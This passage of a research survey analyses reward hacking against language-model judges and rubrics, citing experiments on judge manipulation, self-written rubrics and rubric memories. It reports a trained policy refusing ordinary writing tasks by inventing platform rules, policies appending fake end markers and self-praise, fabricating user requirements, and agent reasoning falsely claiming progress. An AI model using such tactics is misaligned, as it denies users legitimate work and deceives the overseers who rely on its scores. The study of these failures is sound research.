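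Turner's 2025 essay sets a stricter standard for reward optimisation. A system produced by ordinary reinforcement learning would have to choose a higher reward signal over a completed task when it can't have both, do so more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and try to influence the signal itself. Neither the o3 tests nor the Qwen experiments offered a choice between the signal and the task. Turner also points out that Anthropic's models almost never edited their own reward code when they could.

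Commenters on the essay disagreed about how much the distinction matters. One argued that a model that does whatever an untampered reward function would score highly is practically equivalent to one that pursues the reward signal itself, except in the rare case where it can overwrite the reward. Another replied that protecting the reward function matters much more if a model pursues the signal. Opportunities to interfere with the reward are no longer rare when a policy can write to its own rubric or log.

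A policy that acts on its beliefs about the grader might also tamper the first time it noticed an opportunity. Turner argues that training cannot reinforce tampering a policy has never tried, but this would offer little protection against such a policy. The policy might leave the rubric alone if it believed that a monitor penalises tampering, but only while it held that belief, just as the late o3 checkpoint was honest only while it held a similar one.

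## Language-model judges that read text written by the policy, 2024–2026

When a language model grades a policy's answers, the policy can interfere with its own grading without access to a file or a setting, because text in an answer can affect how the grader interprets everything else it reads. Developers now train many models against such judges, so researchers can study the problem in real training runs as well as in gridworlds.

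### One stream of text

In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) define a judge as a function of the samples to evaluate and an evaluation context, which can include instructions, criteria, examples and earlier conversation. The definition treats the samples and the context as separate inputs, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens. It has to infer from wording and layout which tokens belong to the task, the standard and the answer.

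Developers use text markers to show where the policy's answer begins and ends in the judge's prompt. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single message that contains the evaluation rules, the user's instruction, and the answer, with lines marking the answer's start and end. The rules require the judge to treat everything between those lines as the answer. But a policy can write something that looks like an end marker and then continue in the style of an evaluator. Whether this works depends entirely on how the judge interprets the text.

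An answer can therefore change what the judge takes any of these to be:

- the question, by adding requirements the user never made
- the standard, by citing a rule that doesn't exist
- the verdict, by including an assessment of itself

In the notation R(x, y, c), a developer can fix the task x and the rubric c before the rollout, and both stay exactly as written. The judge's understanding of them still depends on the answer y. A causal influence diagram for this set-up needs a node for what the judge takes the standard to be:

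- policy → answer → judge's reading of the standard → reward

Locking the rubric doesn't remove this path.

A policy can learn to exploit many of a judge's mistakes without altering the standard the judge applies. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives the example of a school maths problem in which a model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31. The judge interpreted the question correctly but missed the addition error and accepted the answer.

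### Essays edited against a shared history

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found that a judge's scores can drift away from people's scores without any training. They used one copy of GPT-3.5 as the author and another as the judge. The judge scored a college application essay against a rubric and suggested improvements, the author rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this five times. They started from 23 essays written by people and paid annotators with a background in the humanities to score every version against the same rubric.

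The judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the annotators' scores fell by the last round. Pan and colleagues also had each essay scored by a copy of the judge whose context left out the earlier rounds. Its scores stayed close to the annotators', so a general difference between how GPT-3.5 and people score essays can't explain the inflation. The inflation depended on the earlier essays, feedback and scores, a reward context that the author model had helped to write.

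The gap between the judge's scores and the annotators' also depended on the author and judge seeing the same history. The gap appeared when both saw one earlier round and was larger when both saw three. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though with only 23 starting essays, the comparison could have missed a moderate gap. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model with the same history misread the rubric in the same way.

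GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did, and the annotators scored GPT-4's essays higher in the later rounds. For GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation.

### A policy that invented a rule against answering

This kind of drift ends with the conversation, but training against a judge can build it into the policy. To measure this, Liu and colleagues used a better judge, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold standard" for comparison. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. They then trained policies against these small judges with GRPO and had the gold-standard judge grade the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

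Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges began by imitating the gold-standard judge's own written reasoning, and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

where s is the gold-standard score and ŝ is the small judge's score. On a fixed test set, there was little to choose between the two types. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9.

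Policies trained against non-reasoning judges ended up scoring close to the maximum with their own judge, while their gold-standard scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point didn't help. Giving the judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold-standard judge, raised the judge's agreement to 89.7 but didn't help either.

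Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also earned almost the maximum from their own judges, but their gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The researchers read the outputs of one policy that had succeeded by this measure, trained from Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it was refusing the tasks.

In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy replied that the platform's rules did not allow it to write any text. It added a line suggesting that the response had ended, followed by a comment that the refusal was correct and well explained. It then made up usage rules that prohibited exactly what the user had requested. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 outputs the researchers inspected.

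The gold-standard judge's written reasoning shows why this worked. The judge treated the invented rule as real, concluded that refusing was therefore the right response, reported no adversarial content, and gave a 9. Its prompt had told it to look for answers designed to get a high score. Liu and colleagues reworded the prompt several times and added rules against this tactic, but the tactic still worked.

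Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, did the same as the judge in Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares two answers to the same prompt. On creative writing, the Llama policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, compared with 85% for Gemini 2.5 and 92% for OpenAI's o3. On difficult technical prompts, it won 39% of comparisons against a stronger baseline. Policies trained from two Qwen models did less well on the benchmark, which the researchers attributed to the different starting models.

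Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, learned to change the question by writing out detailed requirements as though the user had made them. Its own response met these requirements. GPT-4.1 tended to take them as genuine, which counted against the competing answer. The policy won 91% of the creative-writing comparisons and 86% of the technical ones, about the same as o3.

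When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without having them imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning, the resulting policies again scored well only with the judges used to train them. Leaving out the imitation hardly changed the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement on the fixed test set, which fell from 85.9 to 85.1. Perhaps imitation passed on the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its skill, so a policy that learned to fool the small judge could also fool the large one. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Either way, a rising score from a stronger judge not used to train the policy is weak evidence that the policy has improved, unless somebody also reads its answers.

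### Rewriting the reasoning that a judge reads

Judges of agents often read a transcript, which is a reward input like a log and usually contains the agent's stated reasoning as well as its actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how far the reasoning alone can change a verdict. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the reasoning in 800 transcripts of agents carrying out tasks on websites, while every action and screenshot stayed the same. No policy learned to make such changes in this experiment.

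In one transcript, the agent had to book a stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. According to the rewritten reasoning, the agent had selected the 30th and the site had confirmed the date. Gemini 2.5 Flash had marked the attempt as a failure because of the wrong date, but marked it as a success after the rewrite.

False claims of progress misled the judges most. They raised the rate at which GPT-4o accepted failed attempts by 27 percentage points and reversed 42% of its correct judgments that an attempt had failed. Making the reasoning sound more confident, without adding false claims, typically raised the error rate by 5 to 10 points. Judges better at interpreting images, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, were harder to mislead, but o4-mini's error rate still rose by 7.5 points when the reasoning falsely claimed progress. GPT-4o remained easy to mislead when it read written descriptions of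 the screenshots, so difficulty interpreting images isn't the whole explanation.

Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the rise for GPT-4o from 27 points to 18, and the rise for o4-mini from 7.5 to 3. But defences that made judges harder to mislead also made them miss more real successes, often by 10 to 20 points. Removing the reasoning entirely prevents it from misleading the judge, but this lowered the share of real successes that o4-mini recognised by about 13 points. The researchers conclude that their defences mostly made the judges stricter rather than better at telling real progress from invented progress.

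If a policy produced such reasoning, training would reinforce it, because it raises the score for the same actions. The experiment can't show whether a policy would learn to produce it. In a smaller test, the researchers instructed one agent to describe its problems faithfully and another to present them confidently as minor. The two completed nearly the same share of tasks, but the judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by about 20 points. That agent was following an instruction and had no reward to gain.

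### Timing the onset with planted biases

It is hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit a judge whose weaknesses are unknown. Wang and colleagues planted a known weakness by adding their bonus for irrelevant features. Their testbed, CHERRL, records the scores of the policy, Qwen3-4B, with and without the bonus.

The onset of hacking is defined as the first step at which two smoothed measures each pass a threshold: the gap between the two scores, and the share of high-scoring responses that contain the feature. The reported onset is the most common result across 12 pairs of thresholds. In the six runs with hacking, the onset ranged from step 68 to step 478.

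Wang and colleagues relate the timing to an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This ratio is the odds that a successful response has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
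| Following instructions | Particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

In both tasks, the policy found a feature sooner when that feature accompanied good work more often. A likely reason is that training on the task makes such a feature more common, even before the bonus has much effect. However, there were only six runs, and the ratio does not measure how common a feature was at the start. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two settings without hacking, the rewarded feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time.

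Once hacking began, most features spread quickly. The rewarded format spread slowly, probably because it was hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. When asked for the format, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. With a larger bonus, hacking began earlier, but the format did not spread faster. Its share of responses took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. This is consistent with GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which removes much of the effect of the bonus's size.

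This kind of hacking is hard to spot one response at a time, because a single answer with a self-satisfied tone looks normal. Monitors that examined individual steps missed the hacking in three of the six runs. An agent that compared early outputs with late ones found it in all six, without seeing the score that excluded the bonus. Its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps.

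### Which tactic a policy learns first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which of a real judge's weaknesses a policy will exploit first. Their judges compare a maths answer with a reference answer. The researchers examined 14 kinds of empty response that judges sometimes accept, including stray symbols, bare claims of correctness and fake system messages.

Training can reinforce a tactic only if the policy tries it and the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the number of responses per training step by the share that use the tactic and by the rate at which the judge accepts it. They call the product the tactic's exposure, which is the expected number of times it earns a reward per step.

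Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step, as in their experiments. It uses tactic A in 3% of them and tactic B in 0.5%, and the judge accepts A 60% of the time and B 90% of the time. The exposures are

$$256 \times 0.03 \times 0.6 \approx 4.6 \qquad\qquad 256 \times 0.005 \times 0.9 \approx 1.2$$

In the main experiments, the policy learned a tactic after the tactic had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. At constant rates, A would earn 500 rewards in about 109 steps and B in about 434, so in a run of 300 steps the policy would learn A, even though B fools the judge more reliably. In practice the rate rises as training reinforces the tactic, so the policy would learn A sooner.

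The difficulty of the task matters too, because GRPO compares each response with others in its group. If the judge accepts a share q of all responses and a share f of those using the tactic, the tactic's average advantage is roughly

$$\frac{f - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

On hard problems, where the judge accepts perhaps 20% of responses, A has an average advantage of 0.4/0.4 = 1. On easy problems, where the judge accepts 65%, it is more likely to accept an honest attempt than A. A's average advantage there is about −0.1, so training makes A rarer.

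B may still displace A later if the policy keeps producing B occasionally. Once most responses use A, the overall acceptance rate approaches 60% and A's average advantage falls to zero, while B's is about 0.6.

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that on its own wrote such empty responses in only 19 of about 175,000 samples. The researchers therefore added them to the examples used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, with each pattern making up 0.3% to 4% of the total. Across 36 main runs with seven judges, the policy learned to exploit the judge in 12. In all 12, the first tactic it learned was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that tactic in six of those runs, and the policy's own frequency alone did so in two. The policy did not exploit the judge on easy problems or in the three runs without added patterns.

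The researchers also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six, they had added only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and exposure predicted the right tactic in all six. In the other four, a fixed rule rejected one of the patterns, and exposure predicted correctly in three. Blocking the pattern the judge accepted most often had no effect in two of these four runs, because the policy was learning a different one anyway.

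A judge's accuracy on a test set was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was right 97.9% of the time, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that judge was built from was right 93.3% of the time, and the policy exploited it in one run of three. The more accurate judge accepted the empty responses more often.

These results cover only short runs of one small policy, with tactics that the researchers had planted. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, nobody planted the invented usage policy, which took at least 700 steps to appear. Multiplying two starting rates is unlikely to predict such a complicated tactic, because the complete version probably had a starting rate close to zero. The policy being trained may have assembled the tactic from parts that each earned some reward, such as ordinary refusals, but Liu and colleagues did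 not trace how it developed.

### A better judge or a bigger lead

Haosen Wang tested whether keeping the judge much more capable than the policy helps prevent hacking, or whether only the judge's own quality matters. Wang trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges saw no reference answer, and all but one were at least as large as the policy.

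Judge quality was how reliably the judge initially scored correct answers above wrong ones. The measure of hacking was the rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. For the smaller policy, this fraction levelled off at 0.98 with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.82 with a 3-billion one and 0.37 with a 7-billion one. Across model families, however, a larger judge did not always mean less hacking. With judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fraction was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

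One comparison tests whether a judge's quality or its lead over the policy matters more. The 3-billion judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion policy, in both size and measured skill, than the 7-billion judge had over the 1.5-billion policy. If the lead protected a judge, the 3-billion judge's fraction should have taken at least as long to reach one half. It took about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion judge. This is evidence against the lead being the main factor. But across all 12 combinations, the effects of judge quality and of the lead were too closely related to separate statistically.

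No combination raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points. The larger policy improved by 5 points when the reward came from the correct answers instead. The smaller one showed no clear gain even with that reward, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges.

The case where the policy is more capable than its judge matters more for overseeing advanced systems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The policy started out slightly worse than the judge at the problems but soon overtook it. After that, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This happened faster with an even weaker judge, which fits both explanations, because a weaker judge is also further behind the policy.

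Kenton and colleagues slowed the hacking by also training the model as a critic that argues the solution is wrong. The judge reads both the solution and the critique, and each role gains whatever reward the other loses. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level instead of declining. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with training on the correct answers.

But the critic's text also goes into the judge's input. Without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake.

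### Judges that commit to an answer first

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers, and train on the ones it accepted. The model answered without reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou found that changing the order in which the judge works brought a large improvement.

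A panel of three judges from different model families still accepted 55% of wrong answers, even though all three had to approve an answer for it to pass. Zhou argues that all such judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so an error that becomes more plausible to one judge tends to become more plausible to the others.

Asking the judge to recompute the solution while checking it left the rate of accepted wrong answers at 72%. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, the rate fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still in view. A judge that works independently and requires an exact match can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. The rate at which it accepts wrong answers therefore can't exceed its own failure rate on such problems, which was about 7%. When Zhou used this kind of judge to provide the reward, the rate of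 accepted wrong answers stayed at zero throughout training.

The guarantee applies only when answers either match or don't, so it doesn't cover essays, which have no single correct version. The Arena-Hard prompt for difficult technical questions instructs the judge to write its own answer before comparing the other two, but Liu and colleagues' second Llama policy, which made up requirements for the user, still won 86% of those comparisons.

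## Rubrics, reference answers and retrieved examples shaped by the policy, 2025–2026

Essays, medical advice and many other tasks have no single answer that a judge could work out for itself first. For these, developers often score each response against a rubric written for that prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

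$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge finds the criterion true of the response and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so a response earns credit by avoiding them. Suppose a rubric assigns weights of 3 to giving the correct dose, 2 to naming a side effect and −1 to citing an invented study. A response that gives the correct dose, omits the side effect and cites no invented study scores (3 + 1)/6, or about 0.67.

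### Who writes the criteria

How far a policy can influence its rubric depends on who writes the rubric and when:

- A fixed author writes it before training. Mahmoud and colleagues took their rubrics from an existing collection, so their policy could exploit a rubric but not change it.
- A model writes or revises it after seeing the policy's outputs. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, have a judge revise the rubric during training.
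- A memory supplies criteria drawn from past rollouts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, share one such memory across all questions.
- The policy writes it, as in Yu and colleagues' *Think-with-Rubrics*.

Guan and colleagues' *EvoRubric* combines two of these, because its policy writes criteria and a memory keeps some of them.

Reference answers can come from outside the policy or from the policy itself. CARE uses answers that GPT-4.1 wrote before training. ARBOR uses the policy's best rollout on a question as the good example when drafting criteria.

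### Full marks for a trivial rubric

In *Think-with-Rubrics*, let g be the share of the dataset's "gold" rubric that a response meets, and s the share of the policy's own rubric. If the policy writes ten criteria in the right format, its reward is

$$0.3g + 0.5s + 0.2$$

Suppose the policy can write a response that meets 70% of the criteria in both the gold rubric and a serious rubric it wrote itself. If it instead wrote a rubric of ten trivial criteria, such as "the response contains a complete sentence", it could meet all of them.

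| Strategy | g | s | Reward without the gold term | Reward with the gold term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious rubric, good response | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Trivial rubric, good response | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Trivial rubric, careless response | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Without the gold term, a trivial rubric earns the maximum whatever the response is like. The gold term makes the good response worth writing, but the best strategy in the table still uses the trivial rubric. A serious rubric pays only if it improves the response enough, which requires

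$$0.3\,(g_{\text{serious}} - g_{\text{trivial}}) > 0.5\,(1 - s)$$

If the policy meets 70% of its serious criteria, writing them has to raise g by more than 50 percentage points, but 10 points are enough if it meets 94%. The policy could do even better by writing only useful criteria that it expects to meet.

The policy also labels each of its criteria as either a principle or a hard rule, which counts double. If it fails three of ten criteria, and those three are principles while the other seven are hard rules, s is 14/17, or 0.82. With the labels reversed, s is 7/13, or 0.54. The gold rubric does not correct this, because its own labels are fixed.

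This incentive did not ruin the policy in the experiments. Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on rubrics and responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, then trained it with reinforcement learning for about 90 steps. Its average score on three instruction-following benchmarks was 56.81 when it was rewarded using only the gold rubric, 57.17 using only its own rubric, and 57.88 using both. A model that reasoned freely and trained on the gold rubric scored 54.01.

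The rubrics got worse when the policy trained only on rubrics it wrote itself. Yu and colleagues gave them to another model to help it judge answers on a separate benchmark. The model was 68.13% accurate with these rubrics, compared with 71.74% with rubrics written before reinforcement learning and 74.55% with rubrics from the policy trained on the gold rubric. The criteria may have become easier, but they may also have been tailored to the policy's own answers, which would make them less useful for judging others.

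A different measurement suggests that the policy had not come to write mostly trivial criteria. On two of the benchmarks, the policy trained only on its own rubric scored 69.00 and 75.45 out of 100 on its own criteria. A policy that had learned to write trivial criteria would have scored close to 100. However, the training was short and started from a model that had just learned to imitate good rubrics, so the policy may have had little opportunity to learn to write trivial ones.

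### Rubrics that receive no credit for the scores they give

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that splits a task into subtasks and delegates them to copies of itself. The parent agent writes a rubric for each subtask, and the software freezes the rubric before the copy starts. The same model later scores the copy's work, and that score is the copy's reward. The environment checks only whether the agent completed the whole task.

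Unlike Yu and colleagues' method, this one does not reinforce a rubric's text based on the score the rubric produces. A lax rubric can still inflate the reward for a subtask, and training could still make rubrics laxer indirectly, because the model uses the same weights to write rubrics and do the work.

In a crafting game, agents trained on their own rubrics succeeded in 72.26% of tasks, compared with 73.10% when Kimi, a much larger external model, wrote and applied the rubrics, a difference within the variation between training runs. In a second environment, where subtasks had no independent check, the success rate was 51.10% with self-written rubrics and 51.93% with a method that rewarded each subtask as a pass or a fail. These results show that a small model can write useful criteria, but they don't show what would happen if training rewarded the model for writing criteria that lead to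 high scores.

Lyu and colleagues also trained the rubric-writing, using outcomes that the policy's own scores could not affect. They ran each subtask several times and had a program or an external judge determine which attempts succeeded. For every successful attempt i and failed attempt j, the loss is

$$\max(0,\ \delta - s_i + s_j)$$

where s_i and s_j are the rubric's scores and δ is the required margin. With a margin of 0.2, a rubric that gives 0.9 to the success and 0.4 to the failure has no loss. A trivial rubric gives both 1.0 and has a loss of 0.2. Trivial criteria, which maximise the policy's own-rubric reward in *Think-with-Rubrics*, are thus a disadvantage here.

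This training raised success to 74.84% in the crafting game and 60.26% in the second environment. Adding a reward for rubrics that merely spread the scores apart lowered the crafting result to 65.77%. A rubric that ranks the attempts in reverse order spreads the scores as widely as one that ranks them correctly.

### Following a rollout into the memory

*EvoRubric* also rewards criteria for separating responses, but combines this with checks on validity and agreement. Removing the separation reward lowered its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 45.13 to 38.92. Whether such a reward helps seems to depend on what else constrains the criteria.

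The reward for a response in *EvoRubric* is

$$S_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{1}{2}F_{\text{memory}} + \tfrac{1}{2}F_{\text{current}} - p_{\text{length}}$$

S_base comes from a rubric that stays fixed throughout training, F_memory from stored criteria and F_current from newly written ones. Long responses receive a penalty. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a user asks how to store insulin. One response advises rolling cloudy insulin gently instead of shaking it. When writing criteria, the policy turns this advice into a criterion worth 6 of the 24 points in a new set.

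A response can affect scores by several routes:

- response → new criterion → scores of the same eight responses
- response → new criterion → memory → scores when the question next comes up
- response → training update → the shared weights that write later criteria

The memory can strengthen an influence. Suppose all four new sets of criteria qualify for use and only one includes a criterion about rolling the insulin. Since F_current is the average over the sets, meeting that criterion adds ½ × ¼ × 6/24, or about 0.03, to a response's reward. If the set then enters an empty memory, and all its criteria still separate the responses at the next visit, meeting the same criterion adds ½ × 6/24, or 0.125, through the memory.

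Mistakes can also accumulate in the memories. Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics checked the memories for 20 prompts. The share of invalid criteria rose from 1.1% after the first pass through the data to 5.1% after the fourth. Without the frozen model that filters criteria, it rose from 12.1% to 39.1%. On a second medical benchmark, the policy trained without the filter scored 47.81, down from 49.25 before training.

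With the filter, the full method scored 45.13 on HealthBench, compared with 39.53 for training with criteria from a separate, fixed model. In a blind comparison on 50 medical prompts, annotators preferred its responses overall on 42% of prompts and the other method's on 28%. This is evidence that a policy can help write the criteria it is trained on and still improve, at least when a model outside its control discards bad criteria.

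ARBOR's memory lets the policy's rollouts on one question affect how its rollouts on others are scored. The policy searches the web to answer questions that require several facts, and the main reward measures how many words its answer shares with a fixed correct answer. An external model compares the best rollout with the worst and the runner-up, then drafts criteria for good searching. ARBOR keeps a draft only if its scores vary within the group of rollouts and correlate with the main reward. After several drafts accumulate, the external model merges them into general criteria, which then help to score rollouts on other questions. One such criterion was used to score 101 groups of rollouts.

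The correlation check ties these criteria to correct answers, but it could also admit a habit that only happened to accompany correct answers in one group. ARBOR gives the criteria little weight, so they can change the difference between two rewards by at most about 0.1. But when every answer in a group is equally right or wrong, the criteria alone determine which rollouts training reinforces, and under GRPO even a small difference in reward then has a large effect.

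A policy can also influence its rubric by causing criteria to be removed. ARBOR drops a criterion after its scores have repeatedly varied too little, which can happen because the policy always meets the criterion or because it never does. A policy that consistently fails a useful criterion can therefore cause its removal without intending to. *EvoRubric* permanently removes a criterion for lack of variation only when all responses show the desired behaviour.

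Liu and colleagues found that the method raised average accuracy by 4.0, 4.2 and 2.0 percentage points over ordinary GRPO for models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Discarding each criterion after one use lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.7 points. The reusable memory therefore seems to help, although these results do not measure how much the policy influences the memory's contents.

### What training does and does not credit

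Two derivations, original to this report, show how GRPO treats these influences, though Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rely on the simplest case of the first in *Before the Rollout Ends*. Their judge predicts whether unfinished coding attempts will succeed, and they note that training is unaffected if all its predictions are too high by the same amount.

For the first result, suppose that a change in a shared rubric turns every reward R_i in a group into aR_i + b, where a is positive and both numbers are the same for all rollouts. The mean becomes a·mean(R) + b, and the standard deviation becomes a·std(R). The new advantage is therefore

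$$A'_i = \frac{aR_i + b - (a\,\text{mean}(R) + b)}{a\,\text{std}(R)} = A_i$$

With a = 1, the change raises every rollout's score by the same amount and cancels out. Padding a shared rubric also leaves the advantages unchanged. If a rubric has n criteria of equal weight and k more are added that every response meets, a score s becomes (ns + k)/(n + k). With five criteria of each kind, scores of 0.2 and 0.6 rise to 0.6 and 0.8, but the advantages stay the same. GRPO therefore does not reward the policy for making a shared rubric easier in this way, apart from a small effect from the constant that implementations add to the advantage's denominator.

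This protection has limits. In *Think-with-Rubrics* each rollout has its own rubric, so a lax rubric raises the score of only the rollout that contains it. Padding a rubric also reduces its influence relative to any other part of the reward. If padding halved the differences in rubric scores, a length penalty would count for twice as much relative to the rubric.

The second result concerns influence that passes through a memory. Let M_t be the memory at update t, and let τ_t be a rollout whose content helps to determine the next memory, M_{t+1}. The contributions of τ_t and a later rollout to their respective updates are proportional to

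$$A(\tau_t; M_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau_t) \qquad\qquad A(\tau_{t+1}; M_{t+1})\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau_{t+1})$$

The earlier rollout may have raised the later rollout's advantage, but the algorithm multiplies that advantage only by the log-probability gradient of the later rollout. Crediting the earlier rollout would require the additional term A(τ_{t+1}; M_{t+1}) ∇log π(τ_t), which the algorithm does not compute. Training therefore does not directly reinforce a policy for giving up reward now to introduce a criterion that favors it later.

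The influence can still persist. Suppose two of eight responses recommend asking a pharmacist, and this advice becomes a stored criterion. When the question comes up again, two of the eight new responses give the same advice. If the responses are otherwise equal, those two score slightly higher, and training reinforces the advice they contain, regardless of how the criterion arose.

*EvoRubric* removes the criterion once every response includes the advice. The habit can remain, because removing the criterion does not reward responses for leaving the advice out. A policy's accidental habit can therefore become a criterion, spread to all its responses and persist after the criterion is gone. Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training suggest that selecting among whole training runs could also reward a policy for introducing such criteria.

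### Separating the judge's mistakes from the rubric's

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways training on a fixed rubric can go wrong. In verifier failure, the judge credits a criterion the response does not meet. In rubric failure, which they call a rubric-design limitation, the response meets the criteria but is worse overall.

To measure verifier failure, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected.

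With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. Both judges made similar kinds of mistake. They accepted responses that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, inferred claims the response never made, or accepted text on roughly the right topic.

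The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require another judge. They sampled responses with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then compared the probabilities the policy assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The gap narrowed as the policy learned to follow the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, this measure's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, while the judge's scores continued to rise.

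To look for rubric failure, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original policy with the one trained with the stronger judge, with and without the medical rubrics. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

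The rubrics may explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding faults. A policy can meet many of the inclusion criteria by writing more. The evidence is correlational, comes from one training run per setting, and depends on the panel's overall preference being a better guide to quality than its rubric scores. Still, the changes went in the same direction under all three panel models, so a more accurate judge alone would probably not have prevented the decline.

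### Repairing a rubric during training

CARE addresses loopholes as the policy finds them. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring response to a prompt with GPT-4.1's reference answer. If the response met a criterion by exploiting a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition. Otherwise, it turns the most important difference in quality between the two into a new or sharper criterion.

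In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only a script. The policy wrote Python code. The judge added a requirement that the script be a sports announcement and not a program.

Breaking a prohibition reduces the reward to zero. Under ordinary averaging, a response that met nine of ten criteria and broke only the prohibition would still score 0.9. Setting the reward to zero removes the incentive for exploitation, but it also means that a good response earns nothing if it breaks a mistaken prohibition.

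These repairs are much more accurate when the judge has a reference answer. Li and colleagues had people check the judge's decisions about loopholes, and the reviewers agreed with 99.1% of those made with a reference answer and 67.1% of those made without one. A policy trained with the full method kept improving against GPT-4.1's answers over 300 steps and eventually won 47% of comparisons. With a fixed rubric, the win rate peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

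CARE also gives the policy some influence over its future rubric. The policy's top response determines which revision the judge considers, and the revised rubric applies the next time the prompt appears, roughly 94 steps later. The judge may add a criterion based on something the response did better than the reference answer. Since the same model scores responses and revises rubrics, a response that misled it could also introduce a mistake into the rubric that later responses could exploit.

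### Repairing a rubric before training

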